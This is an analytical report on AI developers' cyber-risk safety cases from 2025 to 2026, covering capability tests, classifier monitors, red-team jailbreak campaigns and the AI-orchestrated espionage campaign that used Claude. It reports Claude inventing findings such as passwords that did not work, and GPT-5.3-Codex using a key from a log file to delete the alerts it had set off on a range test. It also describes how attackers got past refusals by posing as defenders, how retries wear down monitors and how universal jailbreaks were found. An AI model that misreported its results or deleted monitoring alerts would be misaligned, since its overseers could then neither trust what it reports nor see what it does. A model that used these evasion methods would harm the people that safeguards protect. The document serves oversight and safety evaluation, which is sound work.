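A developer that argues from inability must show that free use of the model would barely raise the success rate above 1%, so that the true figure in the second row is close to 10. If that is right, the last two rows hardly matter, because people who get past the safeguards gain almost nothing.

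A developer that argues from safeguards accepts that there would be 50 successes a year without them and claims that they reduce the number to 14. It has to establish the 90% figure and show that it will hold for as long as the model is on offer. It also has to explain why four additional successes a year are acceptable, which no test of the safeguards can settle.

The speed of repairs matters too. If the jailbreak works on one day in five, the upper end of Anthropic's range, and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the average is 17.2 successes, compared with 30 if nobody repairs the classifier. The lower figure holds only if a day of access gives no more than a day's worth of help. If attackers can get everything they need in an afternoon, they can wait for the next jailbreak, and the total moves back towards 30 even if each jailbreak works only briefly.

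Even the figure of 10 depends on the baseline a developer chooses. Anthropic counted harm beyond what attackers could have done with the tools of 2023, while Google DeepMind counted harm beyond what attackers could do without generative AI. A developer that compares its model with other models already on the market will report less uplift from the same 14 successes.

### How the burdens compare

| | Inability argument | Safeguard argument |
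|---|---|---|
| What the developer tests | The model alone, with refusals removed | The whole deployment, including classifiers, bans, staff and every product that offers the model |
| What it tests against | A fixed set of tasks | People who adapt when a method fails |
| How long the evidence lasts | Until someone finds a better way to draw out the model's abilities | Until someone finds a new jailbreak, so testing has to continue |
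| What it can publish | Most scores and methods | Less, because details of the safeguards help attackers |
| What stolen weights change | Little, if the model really is incapable | The thief can run the model without any safeguards |
| What a false alarm costs | The developer adds safeguards or delays a release unnecessarily | Legitimate users lose help, possibly every day |

Testing a whole deployment takes a lot of work because an attacker needs a gap in only one product, even if the classifiers work perfectly everywhere else. Anthropic sells its models through other companies' platforms as well as its own, and its policy requires the same level of protection there. Anthropic also considered any period in which a technical failure lets harmful answers through somewhat worse than a period with a public jailbreak.

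Secrecy makes outside checks harder. Anthropic kept the details of its threat models internal, and OpenAI published only a summary of a longer report. Both had a good reason, since a list of the requests that a classifier looks for would help people evade it. But the public then has to rely on the developer or on a body with privileged access, which in OpenAI's case was the AI Security Institute. The Institute's access to non-public information made its attacks more effective. A developer can therefore share details with outside testers without publishing them, but it still decides who gets access.

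Stealing a model's weights is the simplest way to defeat a safeguard argument, because classifiers and bans work only on the developer's own servers. Anthropic said it used more than 100 security controls to protect the weights of Opus 4. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which are so large that the limit gives the company time to notice a theft.

Stein-Perlman found the companies' security claims less convincing than their evidence on jailbreaks. He thought the models of the time needed level 3 on a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organisation, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. Google DeepMind claimed only level 2, which he believed but considered too low. OpenAI did not say which attackers it could keep out. Anthropic claimed to be protected against organised crime, but excluded insiders who could get access to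 the systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thought this exclusion might cover many employees, and that outsiders could hack an employee. xAI claimed that it could stop any motivated thief except a state, which he found very implausible. He also pointed out that even if a developer can keep criminals out, a more sophisticated thief could sell or leak the weights to them.

### What changes when the threat is hacking

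The biology arguments all assume few attackers, who each need a lot of help over a long time. OpenAI and Anthropic both described this help as taking weeks or months. Google DeepMind added that making a biological weapon requires restricted materials and specialised skills, and that the many conversations needed give the company more chances to notice misuse. None of these assumptions carries over easily to cyber attacks.

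There are probably many more would-be hackers than would-be bioterrorists, because hacking needs little equipment, can make money and doesn't require a wish to kill people. If 100,000 people try instead of 1,000, the same 90% protection leaves 400 additional successes a year instead of four. Most successful cyberattacks would do far less damage than a biological attack, so a developer could reasonably accept more of them, but it would need to set a different threshold and justify it.

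Retrying also takes little effort. In the invented example, the safeguards stop 90% of people. Suppose they instead stop 90% of attempts, and each new attempt has the same chance of success. Someone who tries seven times then has a 52% chance of getting through, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. A red team's success rate per attempt is therefore of little use without a limit on attempts. Account enforcement can provide that limit if it ends the series early enough, which makes bans and identity checks more important here than against a misuser who needs months anyway.

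Hackers also get feedback quickly. Experts who tested ChatGPT agent on biological tasks found mistakes in its answers that could set a moderately experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. A hacker who gets faulty code can often run it, see the error within seconds and ask for a correction. If a jailbreak makes a model's answers worse, the drop in quality may therefore protect less against hacking than Anthropic hoped it would against weapons. Developers also have less time to react. Clymer and colleagues doubt that their method works where a few requests are enough to cause serious harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open question. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require only a little guidance.

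The hardest difference to handle between biology and cybersecurity is that cyber defenders make the same requests as attackers. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology, and planned exceptions for vetted customers. Few people outside laboratories would notice such a rule, but the same rule for hacking would block much of the ordinary work of security staff and many programmers.

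A broad cyber classifier would also give honest people a reason to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic thought few people would bother to attack its biology classifiers, partly because these block a narrow range of uses. A cyber classifier would block many more people, and some of them would look for a way around it just to finish their work and may share what they find.

Even choosing the test requests is harder, because attacks on computer systems take too many forms for a short list to represent them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing on malware tasks that are especially easy or especially close to harmless programming. If a red team can't get help with those, it probably can't get help with anything worse. But a developer that blocks these tasks will also block a lot of harmless programming. If it allows them for the sake of legitimate users, it can no longer use this cautious test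 and has to show directly that the more dangerous requests are blocked.

Hacking also has some advantages for a safeguard argument. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, which lowers the chance of success even for attackers who get a model's full help. Cyber attacks are also common enough that a developer can compare its predictions with the accounts it bans and the attacks that victims report, whereas a developer that predicts 14 successes a year from a biological threat may never learn whether it was right. The comparison will still miss attacks that nobody traces back to the developer's model.

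## Models close to the threshold, November 2025 to January 2026

At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still argued that their models could not hack well enough to be dangerous. But their newest models passed most of the tests that earlier ones had failed, so the argument had narrower support than in the summer and depended on the few tests the models still failed.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

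OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model for long programming tasks, on 18 November 2025. It scored 76% on capture-the-flag challenges, up from 27% for GPT-5. OpenAI attributed much of the increase to compaction, in which a model condenses its earlier work so that it can continue past the limit on how much text it can handle at once. Hacking involves many dead ends and long logs, so a model can reach that limit quickly.

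OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) placed the model below High but said the company expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". It also explained in a new way what High requires. OpenAI had analysed past incidents that did severe harm, without naming them, and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to operate at scale or avoid discovery. It chose three tests to go with these skills. Excelling at all three was necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so OpenAI could keep a model below High by pointing to one weak result.

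Few weak results remained. On the cyber ranges, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight scenarios for which OpenAI gave a result, including the online shop attack that o3 had failed. It partly completed a seventh and failed the eighth, which required controlling a machine over an unstable connection through an intermediary. OpenAI pointed out that the ranges had no defenders to interrupt an attack and less clutter than a real network, so passing them was limited evidence that the model could attack a real one.

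OpenAI stressed the model's result on CVE-Bench, a public benchmark of real flaws in web applications. The model had to find and exploit the flaws from outside, without seeing the source code. OpenAI measured how often a single attempt succeeded, whereas in the capture-the-flag test the model had 12 attempts at each challenge. A model with a 10% chance per attempt will solve a challenge within 12 attempts about 72% of the time. OpenAI's experts considered the CVE-Bench flaws relatively straightforward, and the company argued that even occasional mistakes, if they kept recurring, would rule out large-scale attacks. It did not specify how consistent a model would have to be to count as High.

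Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5, found no improvement in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The new model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. Irregular concluded that the new model would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. But it had not had time to experiment much with compaction, which OpenAI credited for the improvement in its own tests. In those tests, the model could fill up to ten context windows. Irregular's result therefore supports the inability argument only for a weaker version of the model than the one customers could use.

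OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group seems to have noticed the problem. It agreed that the model was below High but recommended making sure that outside testers draw out a model's full ability. It also asked for harder tests, faster investment in safeguards, and a look at whether models could cause harm outside the two routes in the definition of High.

### GPT-5.2-Codex and the argument from consistency

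On 10 December, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'High'". This committed the company to preparing tests and safeguards in advance, but not to treating each new model as High. OpenAI had gone further on biological risk in July, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

The announcement also described High differently from the Preparedness Framework. Under the framework, a model is High if it automates whole operations or the discovery and exploitation of relevant flaws. In December, OpenAI described High models as ones that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting with an intrusion is a lower bar than automating one, but requiring zero-day exploits against well-defended systems looks stricter than the framework's wording.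 An estimate of how close a model was to High would therefore depend on which description was used.

Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, which it also judged to be below High. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), the advisory group and the company's leadership decided that the model was stronger than its predecessors but still not consistent enough to be rated High.

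| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Range scenarios passed, out of 11 | 9 | 8 |
| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 37% | 79% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 41% | 80% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 43% | 49% |

The range results are weak evidence of which model was stronger. A model passed a scenario if it succeeded at least once in 16 tries, so a difference of one scenario could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.2-Codex failed two scenarios that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved, and was the first model to solve another, by a route the designers had not intended.

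Irregular's figures rose much more, even though it left out the easy challenges this time. It also had compaction on, so part of the increase may come from better elicitation rather than a better model. If so, the November figures understated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do. OpenAI did not report an overall verdict from Irregular on whether GPT-5.2-Codex could automate attacks, although it had done so for the previous two models Irregular tested.

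There is a reasonable case for requiring consistency. Failed attempts leave traces that defenders can notice, and an attacker targeting hundreds of companies can't have a person correct every mistake. GPT-5.2-Codex failed about half the time at evading detection. It also solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of whether a model can plan a multi-stage attack, respect constraints and recover when something goes wrong. This is probably the best evidence that the model was still below High.

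But an attacker can make up for inconsistency by trying again, which was cheap. On challenges that the model solved at least sometimes, Irregular's average cost per success, including failed runs, was $5.90 for finding and exploiting flaws and $32.80 for network attacks. A criminal could therefore afford many failures on such challenges, at least against targets that nobody is watching closely.

### Safeguards before the label

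OpenAI was already using cyber safeguards while it argued that it didn't need them. It had trained its Codex models to refuse to write malware, starting with the first, codex-1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every request in a set of malware cases written by OpenAI's policy experts. OpenAI had added monitoring and account enforcement with GPT-5-Codex and was now expanding both. If the monitoring flagged a request, OpenAI could block the answer, pass the request to a less capable model, or have staff review the account.

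In its December announcement, OpenAI also said it would have red teams try to get past all its defences together, and would run a trusted access programme for defenders. It was piloting the programme by the time it released GPT-5.2-Codex. It was also testing Aardvark, an agent that finds flaws in software and proposes repairs, and planned to offer it free to some open-source projects. OpenAI conceded that no system could completely prevent misuse without severely hampering defensive work.

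Codex also runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access by default. This mainly protects honest users from instructions hidden in a web page or file. Users can turn network access on, so the sandbox does little to stop a user who wants to attack someone.

OpenAI did not argue that these measures were sufficient for either model, or estimate how long a determined attacker would need to get past them. GPT-5.2-Codex did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a test of known jailbreaks across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI found this acceptable because it did not expect people to use a coding model for conversation. That answer is sufficient for a model that can't do serious harm anyway, but a developer that relies on refusals would have to show that the lower score doesn't carry over to hacking requests in a coding session.

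### The espionage campaign that used Claude

On 13 November, five days before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking.

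The attackers had built a framework, a program that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to several copies of Claude. A person chose the target, and Claude mapped its systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. After a person approved the exploit, Claude used it to get in, collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In a shorter post, it said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in the campaign against each target.

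Claude's refusal training didn't stop this, because the operators posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September because the activity went on for so long. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims where it thought this appropriate. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

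#### What outside experts disputed

Critics disputed how much of the attack the AI had done and whether that mattered, though few denied that the attack had happened. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, acknowledged some of the human involvement in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and that Claude could not move from scanning to testing for flaws until a person had reviewed its results. He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten without the AI.

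The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all standard and already detectable by defenders, and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces others could use to look for the same attackers. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for the disclosure but said outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with ordinary tools. Anthropic also had to correct its shorter post, which had claimed thousands of requests per second. The correct figure was thousands of requests, often several per second.

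Dan Tentler, who runs the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else can. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him asking why models would give attackers what they want 90% of the time. But Anthropic's figure of 80–90% was Claude's share of the work, not its success rate, and most of the 30 or so targets apparently resisted the attack. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work.

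*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that other researchers thought AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input. That objection was already weak in November, when GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completed several attacks on emulated networks by itself. Easterly's question about uplift is harder to answer, because the only figure available is Klein's estimate of ten people, which comes from the company that both sold the tool and investigated its misuse.

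### Misuse below a threshold

Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison from July, notes that Anthropic tracked cyber skills under its Responsible Scaling Policy but had set no formal threshold for them, so Claude was not, strictly speaking, below one. But Anthropic had considered dangerous cyber capabilities ruled out when it released Claude Opus 4 in May, so the campaign is still a fair test of what such a judgement means.

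It does not prove the judgement wrong, because spies can use a model that is still below OpenAI's thresholds. Those thresholds are meant to prevent thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a handful of break-ins does far less harm than that.

The campaign does expose a weakness in how developers tested for the threshold. They mostly gave the model a task and left it to work alone. The attackers gave Claude a framework, ready-made tools and a person to check its results, so the passwords it invented slowed the operation but didn't stop it. This also weakens OpenAI's argument from consistency. A model that often makes mistakes may be unfit to run a large operation alone, but it can still let one operator do the work of several. On one reading of OpenAI's definition, such a model already removes a bottleneck to scaling cyber operations, the shortage of skilled people.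 But the definition's examples concern automation, and OpenAI interpreted it that way.

The attackers were also more skilled than those that safety frameworks mostly consider. A state-sponsored group already has competent attackers, and this one gained speed and labour. The AI Security Institute's template could cover that case, but only if the developer compared experts who have the model with experts who don't. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex did not include this comparison.

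Anthropic argued that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse on this scale because the same abilities are crucial for defence. It added that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from the attack. These benefits may justify accepting some risk, but they don't show how large the risk is.

### How much a ban proves

Anthropic's response shows that account enforcement can catch an attack that refusals miss, but one successful investigation is limited evidence for a safeguard argument.

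Timing is the most serious of them. A ten-day investigation could well be fast enough against someone who needs months of help with a biological weapon. But in one example from Anthropic, Claude needed only one to four hours to find a flaw and break in, and in a second it needed two to six hours to extract and sort a database. Bans may have protected some of the targets, but they came after the others had been broken into.

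A detected case also doesn't show how many others went undetected. The campaign attacked many targets at once and sent requests faster than any human could, so it was probably easier to notice than a patient attacker with one target. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used its own private models, and that choosing a closely monitored American one suggested that it wanted to be seen. If she is right, the case is even weaker evidence about attackers who want to stay hidden.

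To use bans as evidence, a developer would need to know what share of attacks it catches. It could hire a red team to run realistic attacks on test networks through ordinary accounts, without warning the staff who monitor accounts, and measure how far the team gets before the first ban. Clymer and colleagues proposed something similar in 2025, with a time penalty for each ban. Anthropic published no such measurement with its account of the campaign.

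### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google DeepMind defined its threshold by harm rather than skill. A model reaches Cyber Uplift Level 1, the company's critical capability level for hacking, if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company also has a lower alert threshold, a test result indicating that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment.

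To connect test results with harm, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years. For each attack, one or two experts estimated how much every stage had cost the attackers and how much of it AI could foreseeably automate. The company then tested models on the skills these attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using them, and staying hidden. It used the results to estimate how much cheaper a model would make an attack. Unlike OpenAI's definition of High, this approach can in principle detect a model that saves a skilled team most of its labour. It is also harder for outsiders to check, because the conclusion depends on the experts' estimates as well as the scores.

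Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appeared in November, the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the skills test, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, though it had better tools and could take more steps per attempt. It found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11, but experts read the transcripts and judged that it could probably have solved them properly. Its score put the model over the alert threshold. Google DeepMind had expected the test to become too easy and had commissioned 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack in several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of these, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

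The score of zero is fairly strong evidence that the model couldn't complete these challenges alone. Google DeepMind normally makes at least ten attempts at each challenge. If the model had even a 10% chance of success on each attempt, it would fail all 130 only about once in a million times. But the company called the results preliminary and didn't report how far the model got in each attack. If it failed at only one stage, a person could have supplied the missing step, as the operators of the espionage campaign did at their review points.

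Google DeepMind relied on safeguards as well as inability when it released Gemini 3 Pro. The safeguards, added as a precaution, included filters and training that let the model discuss known flaws and defensive coding but not give concrete help with an attack. Google DeepMind judged that they substantially reduced the risk and had red teams attack them, but it published no figures on how well they held up. It also had a rule that if it could not rule out that a model had reached a critical level, it would treat the model as if it had. It had done this for weapons risks with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, though later analysis placed that model below the level.

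This is a sensible position for a developer near a threshold, since safeguards are already in place if the capability tests turn out to be wrong. It can also make the argument harder to assess, because the developer can answer doubts about either the tests or the safeguards by pointing to the other, without showing that either is convincing by itself.

### Google's reports in 2026

Google's next Pro model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro. Google again reported that the model had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, in a passage reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. The alert no longer gave much warning because it had gone off at every release since Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the conclusion that the model was below the critical level depended on the harder test and the experts' judgement.

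In April 2026, Google DeepMind added "tracked capability levels" for some kinds of risk to its framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomed these because they require the company to assess and reduce a risk before it becomes severe, whereas earlier versions tied mitigation mainly to the critical levels. Google DeepMind said it already applied safeguards before models reached those levels.

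In 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI, though not necessarily with Gemini. The attacker had planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thought that discovering it first may have prevented this. To counter misuse of Gemini itself, Google used classifiers, built protections into the model and disabled accounts.

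Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, first to vetted defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported that they received it through the Fairwind Program and that, according to Google, the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still assesses the model against the critical level for hacking. It also separately evaluates which cyber requests the safeguards cover and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, and it has sections on account enforcement and trusted access. The Gemini 3 Pro report covered safeguards in about a page and a half.

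At the end of October, Google followed the same order of release with Gemini 4 Carbon, giving it to vetted defenders first. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the model scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of work on software vulnerabilities, and that Google said it outperformed rival models. Releasing it to defenders first makes sense only if its skills would be useful to an attacker, so by then Google was relying at least partly on controlling who could use it.

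## OpenAI's first release resting on cyber safeguards, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. Seven weeks earlier, it had judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High for hacking, but it treated the new model as High and argued that its safeguards made the release acceptable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) sets out this argument. It summarizes a longer internal report that OpenAI kept private, partly because some details could help attackers.

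### Why OpenAI could no longer rule out High

In November, OpenAI had picked three tests of the skills used in past severe attacks. A model had to excel at all three to count as High, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first to do so.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (flaws in web applications, single attempts) | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range scenarios passed, out of 15 | 8 | 12 |
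| Irregular: simulated network attacks | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: evading detection | 52% | 53% |
| Irregular: CyScenarioBench | None solved | None solved |

(Irregular reran its challenges on the older model, so its figures differ from those of December.)

Only one of OpenAI's three tests, the cyber range, shows a clear improvement. The two models did equally well on capture-the-flag challenges. The gain of three percentage points on CVE-Bench is about three more successes in 102 attempts (34 challenges with three attempts at each). Yet CVE-Bench is OpenAI's test of consistency, and OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it wasn't consistent enough. OpenAI didn't publish the pass marks, so an outsider can't tell which test the older model had failed or by how much.

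The range results are more impressive. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the scenario with an unstable connection, which every earlier model had failed. In another, it noticed that a server was running a modified program, found a copy of the program, identified the flaw and took over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them part of the answer. GPT-5.3-Codex failed three scenarios, including one that required it to evade detection software. At first it got round this requirement by using a key it found in a log file to delete the alerts it had set off, but it failed once OpenAI closed that route.

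Irregular's results fit less well with a jump in ability. GPT-5.2-thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI had not treated as High, scored 100%, 80% and 53% in Irregular's three categories, at least matching GPT-5.3-Codex in each. Irregular ran the models in different software, which may explain some of this. GPT-5.3-Codex still solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out an attack in several stages.

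However, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in open and closed-source software. CAISI observed that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI did not say how serious the bugs were or how much CAISI's experts contributed, but automating the discovery of relevant flaws is half of what the second route to High requires.

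### What "cannot rule out" changes

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, though it conceded that it had no definitive evidence. It had taken the opposite approach with GPT-5, releasing the model without High safeguards because the results did not establish a significant cyber risk.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group could have asked for deeper research first, but OpenAI assumed the worse answer, as it had done for biology with ChatGPT agent. Assuming the worse answer is sensible when a question might take months to settle, and it has little downside if the safeguards are ready.

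The reversal is partial because it applies only after a model has passed all three tests. A model that fails any of them still counts as below High by default. If the tests miss a dangerous skill, or evaluators don't draw out the model's full ability, OpenAI never reaches the "cannot rule out" judgment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left out the qualification when he posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). The safety argument is the same whichever version is right, because once OpenAI treats a model as High, it has to show that the safeguards are good enough for a High model.

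### Whom the safeguards are meant to stop

OpenAI aimed its safeguards at what it calls frontier cyber operations, which are sustained campaigns for purposes such as espionage, sabotage or large-scale theft, often with custom-built tools. It distinguished them from ordinary cybercrime, such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware, which its usage policies also prohibit but its High threshold does not cover. It concluded that the risk is best judged across a whole campaign, because a single request reveals too little.

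OpenAI then sorted requests into three categories:

- Low-risk dual use: educational or legitimate security work that could still be of some help to an attacker.
- High-risk dual use: complex exploitation, automated searches for flaws or large-scale scanning, but without theft or damage.
- Harmful actions: working malware, credential theft, data theft or destruction on other people's systems.

OpenAI used these categories to train GPT-5.3-Codex to help fully with low-risk requests, refuse harmful ones, and answer high-risk dual-use requests as usefully as it can without the risky details. In OpenAI's tests, the model followed this policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex but slightly less often than GPT-5.2-thinking.

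A two-stage monitor checks requests, the model's tool use and its answers, using the same design as the biology monitor in ChatGPT agent. A fast topical classifier flags content related to cybersecurity. A slower reasoning monitor then assigns that content to one of the categories, which determines whether it is safe to show the user.

The reasoning monitor's alerts also count against the account. OpenAI keeps a record of strikes, analyses flagged sessions automatically and passes some high-risk cases to human experts. It can warn users, remove their access to the advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban them. OpenAI also held back full access through its API, the interface that lets customers build the model into their own software and automate it. Once full API access opened, companies could choose to attach an identifier to each of their end users, so that OpenAI could act against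 one person without cutting off the company's other users.

#### Trusted Access for Cyber at launch

At launch, any logged-in user could use the model's stronger skills by default, subject to monitoring. Only those who frequently used high-risk dual-use functions had to verify their identity, through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, to keep using them. Approved uses included penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission), taking malware apart to study it, and checking whether an attack would evade detection. Members who often asked for harmful actions could still lose their access.

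OpenAI also had an invite-only tier for security teams that needed more capable or more permissive models, and committed $10 million in API credits to defensive work. It argued that defenders needed a head start because other developers would soon make models with similar skills widely available, including ones with downloadable weights.

Opening the model to everyone and checking identities later avoids shutting out defenders who would never fill in an application. But it gives an attacker some time before the check, and OpenAI did not publish how much high-risk use triggers one. One break-in in the 2025 espionage campaign took Claude only a few hours, so a check triggered by frequent use could easily come too late to protect the first victim.

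OpenAI's account of what an unverified user could get is also unclear. In one place, OpenAI says the monitor blocks all high-risk dual-use content. Elsewhere, it says logged-in users have access to high-risk dual-use capabilities by default and that only "some" high-risk traffic goes to a weaker model. In the tests described below, the monitor blocked everything it classed as high-risk or harmful. If the released version was more lenient, the testers faced a stronger barrier than real users did.

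### How well the monitor worked

A monitor's recall is the share of dangerous content it catches, and its precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. OpenAI set the topical classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample that resembled real traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on a deliberately difficult set, which included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version and cases on the border between low-risk and high-risk dual use.

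| Reasoning monitor, difficult cases | Recall | Precision | Dangerous items missed | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% | About 2 in 9 | 1.7 |
| Model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% | About 1 in 9 | 3.1 |

OpenAI had deliberately accepted more false alarms to miss less. Still, most of the cyber alarms were false, compared with only about a third on ChatGPT agent's difficult biology examples. The two test sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but one would expect more false alarms when defenders and attackers ask for the same things.

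#### False alarms in real traffic

None of these figures applies directly to everyday use. Real traffic contains more easy cases, which helps the monitor, but dangerous requests are much rarer, which lowers precision. In an invented example, one session in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 sessions, it would flag 90 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, or about 11 false alarms for each true one.

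A false alarm is a fairly minor problem when it only sends a programmer's request to a weaker model. It is more serious when a person has to review the account, and OpenAI acknowledged that the resulting "needle-in-a-haystack" problem could delay the detection of real attackers.

#### What the two stages catch together

The reasoning monitor checks only what the topical classifier passes on. If the classifier passes on 90% of dangerous sessions and the monitor catches 88.8% of the dangerous answers in them, the two stages together catch about 80%. Checking the request as well as the answer raises this to at most about 88%, assuming the monitor's errors on the two are unrelated. They probably are related, because a request disguised well enough to evade the monitor may also produce an answer that evades it. But dangerous hacking requests may be easier to recognise as cybersecurity than the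 average cybersecurity request, in which case the topical classifier would miss fewer than 10% of them.

Missing one request in five matters less because OpenAI focuses on campaigns. If an attacker needs five dangerous answers, and each has an independent 80% chance of setting off an alarm, the attacker would get through unnoticed only about once in 3,000 tries. Even a mediocre monitor catches almost everyone who has to get past it repeatedly, as long as someone acts on the alarms. The calculation fails if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because a method that works once is likely to work again.

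### What the red teams found

OpenAI had two groups of testers attack the reasoning monitor, for a total of 3,526 hours.

OpenAI gave one group six examples of prohibited requests and asked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on all six. The group made 21 submissions in 1,375 hours. Six submissions worked on every request, and another 14 worked on at least four.

The other group looked for dangerous content that the monitor let through. They spent 2,151 hours and submitted 279 reports. Two of OpenAI's expert labellers had to agree to confirm a report, and they confirmed 132, or about one miss for every 16 hours of work. This shows that gaps were not hard to find, but it doesn't give an error rate because OpenAI didn't report how many attempts the testers made.

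OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening but that getting past it took "a high level of effort". Six complete jailbreaks in 1,375 hours is about one every 229 hours, which does look like a lot of effort.

That average is a poor guide to how long an attacker would need. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled ones spent longer and found none. Suppose one skilled group had found all six jailbreaks, taking 12 hours for each, and everyone else had spent the remaining 1,303 hours without success. The average would still be 229 hours per jailbreak, 19 times what the skilled group needed. OpenAI could raise the average by hiring more beginners, without making the monitor any better. An attacker also needs only one jailbreak, which may come from someone else.

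The 2025 safety case by Clymer and colleagues avoids this problem by drawing a separate curve for each tester. Anthropic had at least reported the fastest time in its contest on chemical weapons, while OpenAI published only the totals.

#### The AI Security Institute's jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak by hand. The model it tested had its monitor switched on and blocking. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak elicited prohibited content for about 78% of the requests in a test set that OpenAI supplied.

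How worrying this is depends on how many attempts each answer takes. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a 78% success rate within 200 attempts would correspond to about 0.75% per attempt, or some 130 attempts for each answer. An attacker who needed dozens of answers would have to make thousands of attempts, and strikes against the account could stop them early. But the published figure is also compatible with chances that varied a lot between requests, in which case some may have succeeded almost immediately and others never.

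OpenAI did not report including account enforcement in this test or in either red-team campaign. That safeguard could make a ten-hour jailbreak a minor problem, but it has no reported test result. OpenAI also did not say how much inside information the institute had. When the institute attacked ChatGPT agent in 2025, it knew more than an ordinary attacker would.

#### Testing one model and releasing another

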